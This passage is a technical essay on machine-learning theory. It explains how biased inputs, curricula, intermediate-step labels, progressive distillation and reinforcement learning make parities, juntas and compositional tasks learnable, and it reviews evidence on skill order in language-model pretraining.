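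Now keep the target and change the means of the bits to m₁ and m₂. The variance of x₁ becomes 1 − m₁², and x₂ − μ₂ averages m₂ − μ₂. The covariance of x₁ with the target is therefore

(1 − m₁²)(m₂ − μ₂),

which is zero only if m₂ is exactly μ₂ (or if x₁ never varies). The table compares the ordinary parity with a target built for means of 0.5, when both bits have the same mean:

| target | covariance with x₁ at mean 0 | at mean 0.5 | at mean 0.6 |
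|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0.375 | 0.384 |
| (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.064 |

The parity is hard to learn on uniform inputs and easy at a mean of 0.5, while the shifted product is the reverse. With only two relevant bits, a learner could still test all pairs, but the same construction works for any k. When the input means match those used for centring, a product of k centred bits is uncorrelated with any smaller set of those bits, as is a k-parity on uniform inputs. At other means, its covariance with one relevant bit includes a factor for each of the other k−1 bits, equal to the gap between that bit's actual mean and the mean used to centre it. If k = 5 and each gap is 0.1, these factors multiply to only 10^−4, so the signal can be weak even away from the hard point.

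Shifted products are somewhat artificial targets because their values have to be tuned to the bias. Targets with ±1 labels cannot be tuned so finely, because there are only finitely many of them on a given set of bits (256 on three bits, for example). For each of these targets, a relevant bit has zero covariance with the label only on a measure-zero set of biases, such as the mean of 1/3 in the exactly-one-of-three rule. So for a fixed number of relevant bits, almost every choice of separate means gives every relevant bit of every ±1-valued junta a nonzero covariance with the label, though the weakest of these covariances can still be extremely small.

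How hard a function is to learn therefore depends on the input distribution and, as the greedy trees showed, on the learner. Srebro, in *Is A Good Input Distribution All You Need?*, suggests that all functions may be easy with the right input distribution. For juntas, the smoothed results show that most distributions near a given one help, which is a stronger claim than that a helpful distribution exists.

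### Correlated inputs

The guarantees so far for juntas and decision trees assume that the bits within each input are independent. When they are not, testing each bit separately for correlation with the label can fail, even if the bits are strongly biased. If the label is x₁, and x₂ is an irrelevant bit that equals x₁ 90% of the time, x₂ also correlates strongly with the label. A learner that keeps every correlated bit would keep x₂, and in a dataset with many dependencies it might keep almost every bit.

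Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025), in *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, found a way around this for a broad family of distributions. A Markov random field describes the dependencies between bits with a graph. Once the values of a bit's neighbours in the graph are fixed, the bit is independent of all the others. Their learner therefore measures the covariance between a bit and the label separately for each combination of the neighbours' values:

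- For an irrelevant bit, all of these covariances are zero. In the example, fixing x₁ fixes the label, so x₂ no longer covaries with it.
- For a relevant bit, at least one of them is very probably large enough to detect after a random shift.

The adversary chooses the whole distribution. The random shift then changes only the external field, which pushes each bit individually towards one value, and leaves the strengths of the dependencies between bits unchanged. After finding the k relevant bits, the learner recovers the rule by brute force over their 2^k patterns.

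The result requires that the number of relevant bits and the number of neighbours per bit grow no faster than log d, and that the other bits never nearly determine the value of any one bit. The learner also has to know the graph or first recover it with an existing algorithm. Recovering the graph needs no labels, and the learner can reuse it for other targets on the same kind of data.

Here too, a polynomial amount of computation can still be large. The guaranteed covariance is γ²(σe^(−λ)/16)^(k+2), where γ is the chance of failure for a given bit, σ is the size of the shift, and λ is the limit on how strongly the other bits can affect one bit. With k = 5, σ = 0.4, λ = 1 and γ = 0.1, this is about 6 × 10^−17. This is a worst-case bound, and typical covariances could be much larger.

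The algorithm explicitly conditions on neighbours, which ordinary training by gradient descent does not do. The first gradient step of the networks described above contains plain correlations between single bits and the label, so it would also increase the weights of irrelevant bits that depend on relevant ones. Later steps might correct this, but the theorem for neural networks does not cover correlated inputs, which Cornacchia and colleagues leave to future work.

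## Easier targets and intermediate steps instead of easier inputs

Biased inputs make a parity easier to learn without changing the function behind the labels. Training can also become easier when the inputs stay uniform and the labels change. Suppose that d = 100 and the target is the product of x₃, x₁₇, x₄₂, x₅₈ and x₉₀. Someone who wants to help the learner can provide:

- Easier inputs for the same function. The bits are biased, and every label is still the product of all five.
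- Easier functions of the same inputs. The inputs are uniform, but some carry the label x₃ or x₃x₁₇ instead of the full product.
- Labels for the intermediate steps. Every input comes with the running products x₃, x₃x₁₇, x₃x₁₇x₄₂ and so on, up to the full product.

With easier inputs, a learner can find the relevant bits only through their correlation with the label, which may be weak. Easier target functions provide much more information. If uniform inputs are labeled with the value of x₃, each example rules out about half of the remaining candidates among the other 99 bits, so 14 examples identify x₃ with a probability of over 99%.

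Labeling the steps does this for all the relevant bits at once, because multiplying two successive running products gives the bit that was added. For a 20-parity on 100 bits, 20 examples with every step labeled are almost always enough to identify all 20 positions. With only the final labels, a learner needs at least 69 examples and then has to find S among 5.4 × 10^20 possibilities.

Writing down the running products of a sparse parity requires knowing S, whereas choosing a bias takes only a rough idea of k.

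An easier function can also be an intermediate step in computing a harder one. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies machines that read a string of T symbols and update an internal state after each one, using a fixed but unknown rule. The state after the first ten symbols is an intermediate step for a 100-symbol string and the final answer for the string of just those ten symbols.

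They compare learners that see only the final state, learners that see every state, and learners that choose which states to see. Learning from final states alone is computationally intractable in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Seeing every state removes this obstacle, but the number of labels then grows at least in proportion to T. Their algorithm chooses which states to see, learns short stretches of the computation and chains them together. The number of labels it needs grows more slowly than any power of T.

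### Composing hidden permutations

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a task that resembles multi-step reasoning and is hard for the same reason as parity. A permutation rearranges N elements, sending no two to the same place. The learner has to discover k hidden permutations π₁, …, π_k, which are the same for every input. Each input contains k random permutations σ₁, …, σ_k and a starting element x. The label is the element reached by starting from x and applying π₁, σ₁, π₂, σ₂ and so on, up to σ_k.

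For example, let N = 5, k = 2 and x = 2. If π₁ sends 2 to 4, σ₁ sends 4 to 1, π₂ sends 1 to 5 and σ₂ sends 5 to 3, the label is 3. The learner sees σ₁, σ₂, x = 2 and the label 3.

The visible permutations represent facts stated in a question, and the hidden ones represent background knowledge. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model has to work out what day John plays from a prompt with the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. The fact that a quarterback plays football is not in the prompt, so the model has to supply it.

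For k = 16 and N = 5, there are about 2 × 10^33 possible sets of hidden permutations, and fewer than 100 random examples contain enough information to identify the right one. But Wang and colleagues prove that a statistical query learner given only k-fold examples must make N^Ω(k) queries or use a tolerance as small as N^(−Ω(k)).

A short calculation, separate from their proof, shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose a learner guesses all k hidden permutations, and its guess for πᵢ sends mᵢ of the N elements to the right place. The guess then agrees with the label more often than chance by

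(1 − 1/N) · (m₁ − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (m_k − 1)/(N − 1).

A factor is zero when mᵢ = 1, which is the number of elements a random permutation gets right on average. A guess with 15 of 16 permutations fully correct can therefore still score only at chance, much as a parity guess with four of five correct bits scores 50%. For random guesses, each factor typically has size 1/(N − 1). With N = 5 and k = 16, the product is typically about 2 × 10^−10, and detecting a correlation this small takes roughly 3 × 10^19 examples.

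### Learning from shorter compositions

The task becomes learnable when the training data include compositions of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to k steps. Wang and colleagues obtain this result for a cyclic version of the task, in which a composition can start at any of the k steps and wraps around after the last.

One-step examples reveal the hidden permutations almost directly. If the starting element is 2, the answer is 1 and σ₁ sends 4 to 1, then π₁ must send 2 to 4. With k = 16 and N = 5, there are 80 such facts, and about 400 random one-step examples would cover them all. The longer examples train the network to chain results it already has, and contain no further information about the hidden permutations.

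The network is a transformer with log₂ k + 1 attention layers. In an attention layer, each position computes a set of weights over all positions and takes the weighted average of what they contain. The layers can solve the task as follows:

1. The layer nearest the input stores the hidden permutations. The position for element j at step i puts all its weight on the position for πᵢ(j), which contains σᵢ(πᵢ(j)), the result of one full step.
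2. The next layer looks up where that step ended and copies the result of the following step from there, which gives two-step results.
3. Every further layer doubles the number of steps, so five layers are enough for k = 16.

The curriculum follows the same order. It starts with one-step examples and doubles the number of steps at each stage. Each stage takes one large gradient step on the attention weights and one on the output weights. Wang and colleagues prove that this learns the k-fold task from about k⁴N⁶ examples per stage, ignoring logarithms and constants. This bound matters because it is polynomial in both k and N. For k = 16 and N = 5 it is about a billion examples per stage, while a purpose-built learner would need only a few hundred to collect the 80 facts.

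### Why the mixture is also enough

The same number of examples is enough when the network trains on all the lengths together, in no particular order. The layers still learn in order. All attention weights start at zero, so every position averages equally over all positions. This average carries no information about the question, and a layer that receives only such averages gets no gradient.

At the first gradient step, only the bottom layer can learn, and it learns from the one-step examples. It then passes on real one-step results, so the next layer starts to receive a gradient from the two-step examples. Each training step allows one more layer to learn. With a finite sample, the gradients of the layers that cannot yet learn are small but not exactly zero, and the proof bounds the resulting errors.

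For parities, by contrast, Abbe and colleagues proved in 2023 that shuffling requires extra training steps when easy inputs are very rare. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues give every length equal weight, so with k = 16, four fifths of the mixture consists of compositions shorter than the target. They did not study mixtures in which short compositions are rare.

They tested the theory on three transformers:

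| transformer | training data | result |
|---|---|---|
| five layers, as in the theorem, N = 5 | 1-, 2-, 4-, 8- and 16-fold, in stages | learned the 16-fold task |
| four layers, as in the theorem, N = 5 | 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-fold, mixed | learned the 8-fold task |
| standard encoder, trained with the Adam optimizer | 100,000 examples, 1-, 2- and 4-fold, mixed | learned the 4-fold task |
| the same standard encoder | 4-fold only | did not learn |

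In the staged run, the error for each length fell to zero after that length's stage. The standard encoder is the best evidence that the effect does not depend on the special design, because this encoder had learned embeddings and the usual extra layers. But it was tested only on four-fold compositions, where the gap between easy and hard cases is smallest.

The theorems assume that k is a power of two. They also fix the value matrices, which determine what each position copies from the positions it attends to. These matrices contain no information about the hidden permutations, but they give the network the layout of the solution. Wang and colleagues show that if the value matrices started at zero, their gradient would be zero on average, so learning them would require something more.

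### A half-trained teacher

In the composition task, someone has to supply the answers to the shorter problems. For a parity, another network can do this without being given S in advance.

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher is usually fully trained, but in progressive distillation the student learns from a series of checkpoints saved during the teacher's training. *Progressive Distillation Induces an Implicit Curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu et al., 2025) uses a parity of 6 bits out of 100 to study why this helps.

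Their teacher had 50,000 hidden neurons and their student had 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed near 50% for almost 10 million steps and then rose sharply. The researchers saved checkpoints at the beginning, middle and end of this rise, after 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. They trained each student on one checkpoint for a million steps and then on the teacher's final version. Only the student trained on the middle checkpoint reached 100% accuracy.

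A fully trained teacher outputs the parity itself, so on uniform inputs its outputs are uncorrelated with each individual bit and give the student no more information than the original labels. A half-trained teacher computes some other function of mostly the same bits, and that function usually correlates with them individually. Panigrahi and colleagues found that, midway through the rise in the teacher's accuracy, these correlations were much larger for the six relevant bits than for the rest. The correlations faded as training continued, so the less accurate teacher was more useful to the student.

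The experiments rounded the teacher's outputs almost to +1 or −1, so the student learned from which labels the teacher gave, not from the teacher's confidence in them. Soft probabilities therefore do not explain the benefit.

Panigrahi and colleagues also proved a version of this for two-layer networks trained in two phases. After the first phase, the teacher's output has a correlation of at least order 1/k with each relevant bit and a much smaller one with the others. The student can therefore find the relevant bits from about k² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas it would need about d^(k−1) with the labels alone. For d = 100 and k = 6, that is 36 examples instead of 10 billion, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. The final teacher is as unhelpful as the labels only if it is nearly perfect, because a teacher with a small error ε may still have a correlation of order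 ε with the relevant bits, which a student could detect from about 1/ε² examples.

This curriculum leaves the inputs uniform and changes the function that labels them. The teacher still has to do the computation to find S, which took 10 million steps with 500 times as many neurons, and the student gets the result through the checkpoint. Distillation therefore makes sense when the aim is to train one or more small networks, but it does not reduce the computation needed to learn a parity from scratch.

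Language models showed a similar pattern. For a model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the best intermediate checkpoint was the one whose predictions relied most on the immediately neighbouring words. Progressive distillation also helped students trained on text from Wikipedia and books predict missing words more accurately, and after fine-tuning they scored 0.9 points higher on average on other language tasks. The early checkpoints used for these students seem to teach short-range patterns before long-range ones, but real text has no known set of relevant bits to check this against.

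### Parity with worked steps

Labels for intermediate steps make even the parity of all d bits easy to learn. For example, a network that has computed the product of the first ten bits only has to multiply it by the eleventh. Each step is a parity of two symbols, which a learner can find easily. But data collected from people would probably include the steps only some of the time.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) models such data. Every training sequence starts with d uniform bits. In a share p of the sequences, all the running products follow, ending with the parity, and in the rest only the parity follows. A transformer learns to predict each symbol from the ones before it, as language models do.

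With d = 50 and p = 0.75, the transformer soon learned to write out the steps and get the parity right. With p = 0.25, it still did no better than guessing under greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next symbol) after more than 10 million sequences. The threshold was close to p = 1/3.

The threshold arises because the network learns the long sequences quickly but the one-step parity is too hard for it to learn, so it can predict the answers in the short sequences no better than chance.

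1. The first output symbol is x₁ in every long sequence and, by chance, in half of the short ones. Its probability is p + (1 − p)/2, which is above one half, so greedy decoding always outputs x₁.
2. The network then has to continue or stop. Among sequences that start with x₁, long ones have weight p and short ones have weight (1 − p)/2.
3. Continuing is the more probable choice only if p is larger than (1 − p)/2, which means that p is above 1/3. Otherwise the network stops and gives x₁ as the parity, which is right half the time.

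The network below the threshold has still learned the method. When it samples its outputs according to their probabilities, it writes a long, correct solution with probability p and guesses otherwise. Its accuracy is therefore (1 + p)/2, or 62.5% for p = 0.25.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs according to a reward, can take advantage of this. One simple method keeps only the model's correct answers and trains on them again. All the long answers survive but only half of the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double in every round:

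| initial share of worked sequences, p | rounds until the share exceeds 1/3 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | 19 |

Once the share passes 1/3, greedy decoding switches to long answers and accuracy jumps to 100%. In the experiments with p = 0.25, this happened after very little reinforcement learning, and the average answer length grew from one symbol to 50.

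Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the two phases together learn the parity in a number of steps polynomial in d, as long as p is not exponentially small. The theorem covers a chain of linear models that are given the product of the latest output with each input bit as features, and it assumes a reward that checks every step. In the experiments, ordinary transformers usually succeeded with a reward for the final answer alone.

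The table counts only the rounds of reinforcement learning. Before those rounds, the model must learn the steps from the rare worked sequences, which takes longer as p falls. When reinforcement learning started too early, the answers grew longer but were not always correct. In an experiment on multiplying two seven-digit numbers with p = 0.1, the model did not learn from the worked examples in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for following a path through a graph, where rewarding final answers works only if enough of the training problems need few steps.

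### Rewarding or revealing part of a solution

A model that can already multiply two bits may still have to find which bits to multiply. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents this search as a tree. At each step, the model either picks one of about d positions at random and multiplies its bit into the running product, or stops. The probability that it picks the right k positions and then stops is about d^(−(k+1)).

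A reward for the final answer hardly guides this search, because a wrong set of positions also gives the right answer half the time. The useful signal is about d^(−(k+1)), and detecting it takes the inverse square of that, or d^(2k+2) samples. Bu and colleagues prove that two curricula need only about (k+1)d² samples. One rewards the model for the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, and so on. The other gives the model the beginning of a correct solution, and less of it at each stage. In both, the model learns only one new choice at a time, and the signal for that choice is about 1/d.

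For d = 100 and k = 5, the two figures are 10^24 and 60,000. This comparison overstates the curriculum's advantage, because there are only about 75 million such parities and a learner could test them all. In an experiment with 3 relevant bits out of 8, training needed about 1.6 million samples without a curriculum and 76 with the curricula, but there are only 56 possible parities of that size. Most of the gap arises because this kind of reinforcement learning searches inefficiently. The curricula also depend on a source of rewards that can check the partial parities, which are themselves labels for intermediate steps.

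*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, a method that adjusts how much of a worked solution to reveal separately for each problem, instead of in fixed stages. The model sees the beginning of the solution and attempts the rest several times. If the average reward reaches a threshold, the model sees less of that solution next time. Otherwise it sees more.

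They tested it on a chain of parities. For each of 16 input bits, the model writes one bit of its own choice and then the parity of that bit, the input bit and the previous parity. A model that guesses gets all 16 parities right, and so receives the full reward, once in 65,536 attempts. If it is shown all but the last step, it succeeds half the time.

A language model with a billion parameters learned the task with AdaBack in under 700 iterations, from 1,024 training examples. With supervised training on the same solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned only the format. An earlier method, R3, which reveals different lengths of the solutions in no set order, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations. Order mattered a great deal here, unlike in Wang and colleagues' composition task.

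The gains on school mathematics were smaller. The fairest comparison is with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, because both methods use the worked solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the billion-parameter model scored 36.7% with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, 39.2% with AdaBack alone and 43.2% with supervised training followed by AdaBack. Without prior supervised training, R3 beat AdaBack with a score of 41.5%. Amani and colleagues found no benefit for models that could already solve nearly all the training problems.

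Other evidence suggests that order matters less for pretrained language models than the theorems might imply. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-to-hard training with random sampling on synthetic deductive reasoning problems. Across several model families, with both supervised and reinforcement learning, the curriculum had no consistent advantage for the same training budget. This result is about order, so it does not conflict with the finding that a mixture of short and long compositions is enough.

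### Which methods still learn from input-output examples

A learner works from input-output examples in the strict sense if every label it receives is the target's own value on the given input. Biased inputs meet this condition. Most of the methods in this section do not:

| method | what the learner receives besides the target's own labels | where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| shorter compositions | answers to shorter problems | someone who can solve them |
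| progressive distillation | labels from a half-trained network | a teacher that has done the search |
| worked parity sequences | running products in a share of the data | someone who knows the steps |
| rewards for partial parities | whether a partial answer is right | someone who knows the relevant bits |
| AdaBack | beginnings of correct solutions | someone who has solved the problem |

Shorter compositions can be seen as either easier targets or easier inputs. If the target is only the four-fold function, one-step answers are labels from a different function. But the standard transformer in Wang and colleagues' experiment received the number of steps as part of its input, so it was learning a single function, and the one-step examples were its easier inputs. People who collect arithmetic or reasoning problems of different lengths usually describe their data this way too.

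The same redescription would be artificial for a sparse parity. One could define a function that takes a number m and returns the product of the first m relevant bits, but labeling its easy cases would require knowing some of those bits.

In progressive distillation, the teacher learned from ordinary labels, so teacher and student together learn from input-output examples alone, and the lower bound for uniform inputs still applies to their combined training. The bound no longer applies when the learner receives worked steps, rewards for partial answers or revealed solutions, because it assumes the learner lacks this information. If nobody knows how to break the target into steps, these three kinds of help are unavailable, and the remaining options are to find easier inputs or train a teacher.

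## Whether real training data contains the needed easy cases

For parities, researchers had to supply the biased inputs, shorter problems or worked steps themselves. Real training data might provide the same help without anyone arranging it, because it is structured and comes in a natural order. This hope combines three claims:

- The inputs are far from uniform.
- Easy instances of hard rules occur often enough to learn from.
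- The easy instances come before the hard ones.

Each claim can hold without the others. An encyclopedia with a long appendix of products of random ten-digit numbers is far from uniform, but it may contain too few small products to learn multiplication from. Even if it contains enough, they may come last in the training order.

### Structure in text

Text as a whole is far from uniform. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small language model on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text, using a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. If the tokens were uniformly random, each would carry 15 bits of information. The trained model reached a perplexity of 11.2 on new text, meaning its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 11.2 equally likely tokens. That is 3.5 bits per token, so structure in the text accounts for at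 least 11.5 of the 15 bits.

Parts of the data can be almost uniform despite this average. Payment card numbers, for example, end in a check digit that depends on all the other digits, much as a full parity depends on all its bits. The text around a card number has plenty of structure, but this doesn't make the number shorter or its digits more likely to be zero. A model could still learn the rule from web pages that explain the method and work through an example, but it would then be learning from intermediate steps rather than from biased inputs.

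The theorems on random bias do not answer this question either, because most of them assume independent bits, while the words in a sentence depend strongly on each other. The first claim is therefore true of text in general but gives little information about any particular rule.

### Measuring difficulty

Checking the second claim would require counting the easy cases of a given rule. This is simple for a parity, whose easy inputs are those with few −1s. There is no agreed way to do it for text, since no rigorous definition of data difficulty is universally accepted, according to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026). Researchers use substitutes such as a model's error on an example, or the number of training steps it needs to learn the example.

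Measuring difficulty by a model's own error is circular. An example then counts as easy because the model predicts it well, so finding that models learn easy examples first would be no surprise. Other measures, such as length, avoid this problem but can miss what makes an example hard. A short question, for instance, may depend on an obscure fact.

How difficulty is measured also affects how well a curriculum works. *LLM Complexity* (2026) uses the same kind of easy-to-hard fine-tuning schedule to compare several difficulty scores, including length and running time. A new score designed for language models gave the highest average accuracy. A curriculum that fails may therefore have used the wrong measure of difficulty.

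### Training without easy cases

In controlled experiments, researchers don't have to count the easy cases in the data, because they decide how many to include. Ran-Milo and colleagues ran such experiments on reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer.

In the task behind the theorems, the input lists the links of two separate chains, each with n points, in arbitrary order, and gives a starting point on one of them. The model names one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it receives a reward if that chain is the one it started on. Problems that start near an end are easy because they need only a few steps.

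Ran-Milo and colleagues analyzed a one-layer transformer without the usual softmax. It starts with a slight preference for stepping forward along a chain over stepping backward, but also has a noticeable chance of switching chains. They proved two contrasting results:

- Suppose a share c of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end, and the others start far away. After a training time of order n²/(cε²), each step is a correct forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds even for problems longer than any in training.
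- If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behavior stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

The second result has a cause similar to what makes parities hard to learn. When the model jumps to a distant point, symmetry makes it equally likely to finish at either end. The reward is then random, so only attempts without such a jump provide information about which steps are good. If the model jumps on 30% of its steps, it avoids jumping in 49% of attempts at a problem that needs two steps, but in less than 0.1% of attempts at one that needs 20.

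The bound on training time grows as 1/c, so reducing the share of simple problems from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten. But the analysis assumes exact gradients. With real samples, rare easy cases would slow training more, as they do for parities.

In the experiments with language models, Ran-Milo and colleagues used problems closer to parities. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on shuffled systems of equations modulo 2. Each unknown variable is the sum of at most two others, sometimes with a constant added, so the answer is a parity of some of the given values, possibly flipped. The equations determine which values are relevant, unlike in a sparse parity, where these are hidden. The model still has to work through the equations in a suitable order. The difficulty of a problem depends on the length of its longest chain of dependencies.

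After training only on problems of the hardest level, 15, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level, which is close to guessing because every answer is 0 or 1. Training on an equal mixture of all levels up to 15 raised accuracy to 96.2%. When trained only on levels up to 10, the model still solved 91.6% of level 15 problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from another company, showed the same pattern.

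The mixture also contained more variety, which could have explained the improvement. To rule this out, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared training sets with the same number of difficulty levels, the same share of the hardest problems and the same training budget:

| model | difficulty levels in training | accuracy on the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 5, 10, 15 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 13, 14, 15 | 52.9% |
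| small model trained on worked solutions | 10, 13, 17, 20 | 80.2% |
| small model trained on worked solutions | 17, 18, 19, 20 | 48.2% |

(The small model solved arithmetic word problems and had 128 attempts at each, so its scores are not comparable with those of Qwen.)

This is strong evidence that easy cases can determine whether a model learns. The training problems came in no particular order, so the easy cases only had to be present, not come first. But training only on very simple problems also failed, and both models already had useful skills before reinforcement learning began. The researchers also added the easy cases themselves, as a third or a quarter of the problems, so the experiments don't show whether data that nobody designed would contain enough of them.

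### A stable order of skills from shuffled data

The third claim often fails for language models. Developers often shuffle the text before pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token), which removes any natural order. Yet models still acquire skills in a fairly regular order.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed the "implicit curriculum hypothesis", under which models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, with simple skills before the more complex ones that combine them, and this order is similar across models.

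They tested it on models from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia), with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they evaluated about 20 checkpoints from at most the first trillion tokens of training. They used 53 simple tasks and 38 composites. For example, turning "run" into "running" and writing a word in capitals are simple tasks, and turning "run" into "RUNNING" is a composite of the two. They counted a skill as emerging at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

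Copying came first in all the models. Simple operations on letters, reading facts from a short passage and working out what a pronoun refers to followed. Logic, world knowledge and arithmetic with several steps came later. Liu and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of models with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated:

| when a skill counts as learned | average correlation | lowest correlation |
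|---|---|---|
| accuracy passes 80% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| accuracy passes 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| accuracy reaches 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| accuracy reaches 50% of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The agreement is much weaker when the threshold is relative. Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds are misleading, since a weak model can reach one without being able to do the task. If its accuracy peaks at 10%, for example, it passes the 80% relative threshold at 8%. This is a reasonable defense of fixed thresholds, but they are also biased. Skills that never emerge all tie for last place, so two models that fail at the same tasks appear to agree on the order.

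Composite skills usually came after their components, but with many exceptions. Of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues checked, the composite emerged no earlier than either component in 54, before one component in 19, and before both in 3. The last three all involved naming a first letter. That component's test uses whole sentences, while some composite tests use single words, so the composite test may not always have been the harder one.

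Liu and colleagues could also use a model's internal representations of the other tasks to predict how its accuracy on a composite task would develop. For every model, the average error was higher when they used only the simple tasks. This suggests that composites share something their components lack, so knowing the components may not be enough to perform the composite.

The mix of training data does not seem to determine the order. The orders for Amber, which learned mainly from ordinary text, and Crystal, which learned from much more code, had a correlation of 0.87. Liu and colleagues also cite Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, who found that mathematical skills emerge in an order resembling the human curriculum even when the data come in random order.

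A likely explanation is that gradient descent learns whatever already gives it a signal, as in the staircase functions and in the transformer that learned compositions from a shuffled mixture. Copying may also come early simply because text contains a lot of repetition. Both factors could be at work, and the study cannot separate them because it did not vary the training data.

### Skills that never emerge

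The stable order does not show that models need easy cases to learn a hard skill. Liu and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for models with about a billion parameters to solve eventually, which largely excludes skills that no model can learn.

A model may also lack a skill for reasons other than missing easy examples. On most composites that involved spelling a word backwards, accuracy stayed near zero throughout training. The data may have lacked easy examples of reversal, but language models also process tokens instead of letters, which makes any spelling task harder. Training may also have been too short, or the text may have contained very few examples of reversal of any difficulty.

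A direct test would remove the easy cases of one skill from the pretraining data, keep the hard ones and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then failed to learn the hard cases even after much more training, the missing easy cases would be the likely reason. Ran-Milo and colleagues ran a similar test, but in reinforcement learning on narrow tasks.

### Training on logic before language

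Cheng and colleagues varied what models learned first. They generated formal proofs from 247 rules of logic and trained one model on about 2.6 billion tokens to produce the next step of each proof. They then discarded the parts of the model tied to the logic vocabulary and trained it on the 100 billion tokens of web text. Other models started with bracket matching, with sorting and set operations, or with the text itself.

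| first training stage | final accuracy on 17 simple tasks |
|---|---|
| logical proofs | 87.4% |
| bracket matching | 80.3% |
| none | 77.3% |
| sorting and set operations | 76.8% |

The model trained first on logic reached 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without a first stage. That is many times more tokens than the logic stage used. Sorting and set operations did not improve final accuracy, so the content of the first stage seems to matter, not just the presence of structured data.

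The order in which skills emerged changed little. Across 14 tasks, the rank correlation between the order in the model that began with logic and the order in the one that began with text was 0.80, about the same as between different models in the study by Liu and colleagues. Starting with logic therefore mainly sped up learning. But the order did vary somewhat, since the correlation between the models that began with logic and with bracket matching was only 0.56.

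These results are preliminary. The model had only 254 million parameters, and Cheng and colleagues did one full training run per condition. They kept only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage reached 80%, which favors those models over the baseline. Three of the 17 tasks had six or fewer test questions. The models predicted ordinary text almost equally well, with perplexities of 11.07 with a first stage of logic and 11.18 without a first stage.

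Logical proofs also aren't easy instances of the language tasks, although they share some abstract structure with sentences, such as the need to track which symbol refers to what. The experiment therefore shows that early training on other data can help, which is different from learning a rule from its easy cases first.

### Curricula in practice

Easy-first order may not matter a great deal for ordinary tasks, since deliberate curricula often haven't brought clear gains. In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024) point out that curricula never became a standard part of deep learning. They cite a large-scale 2021 study by Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur that found only marginal benefits.

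They explain this by the size of modern networks. Their model task resembles a parity of two bits. Points fall into four clusters, and the label depends on two directions hidden among many irrelevant ones. The easy points come from clusters whose centers are up to three times as far out. A two-layer network needs at least four neurons, one for each cluster.

With only four neurons, random initial weights often leave a cluster without a neuron, and training may never correct this. A curriculum that starts with the easy points corrects it in more networks than showing the same points in random order. At intermediate noise, the curriculum reached a lower error. With very little noise, it covered slightly fewer clusters than random order, and with a lot of noise nothing helped. In a network with many neurons, some are likely to start near each cluster, so the curriculum has little to correct.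 Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found the same trend on realistic datasets.

The explanation is plausible for tasks with a few hidden features. It is less plausible for longer parities, where a curriculum still helped a network with 65,536 neurons learn a parity with five relevant bits. A large network can compensate for poor initial weights, but those weights may still help little when many features have to be right at once.

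Recent tests of data order in pretraining also give mixed results. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes models trained on text sorted by measures such as length and vocabulary variety. In three settings, a model performed best partway through training, before it reached the hardest text. The researchers then shuffled the text used up to that point and trained a new model on it. This model did better than one trained on a random sample of all the text, but worse than the original ordered run, so leaving out the hardest text explains only part of the gain.

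This is some of the clearer evidence that order itself can help, because both runs used the same text. But the comparison somewhat favors the ordered runs, because the researchers chose the settings and stopping point where those runs performed best.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) also keeps the text fixed and changes only its order. It compares Pythia models of several sizes trained with random order and with three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases, but the order of the data affected how long they spent in each. Random order made training less stable in small models, and the difference narrowed in larger ones. This fits the idea that large networks need curricula less. Sorting the text also changed which sources came early, so the effects may not be due to difficulty alone.

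### When starting with easy cases fails

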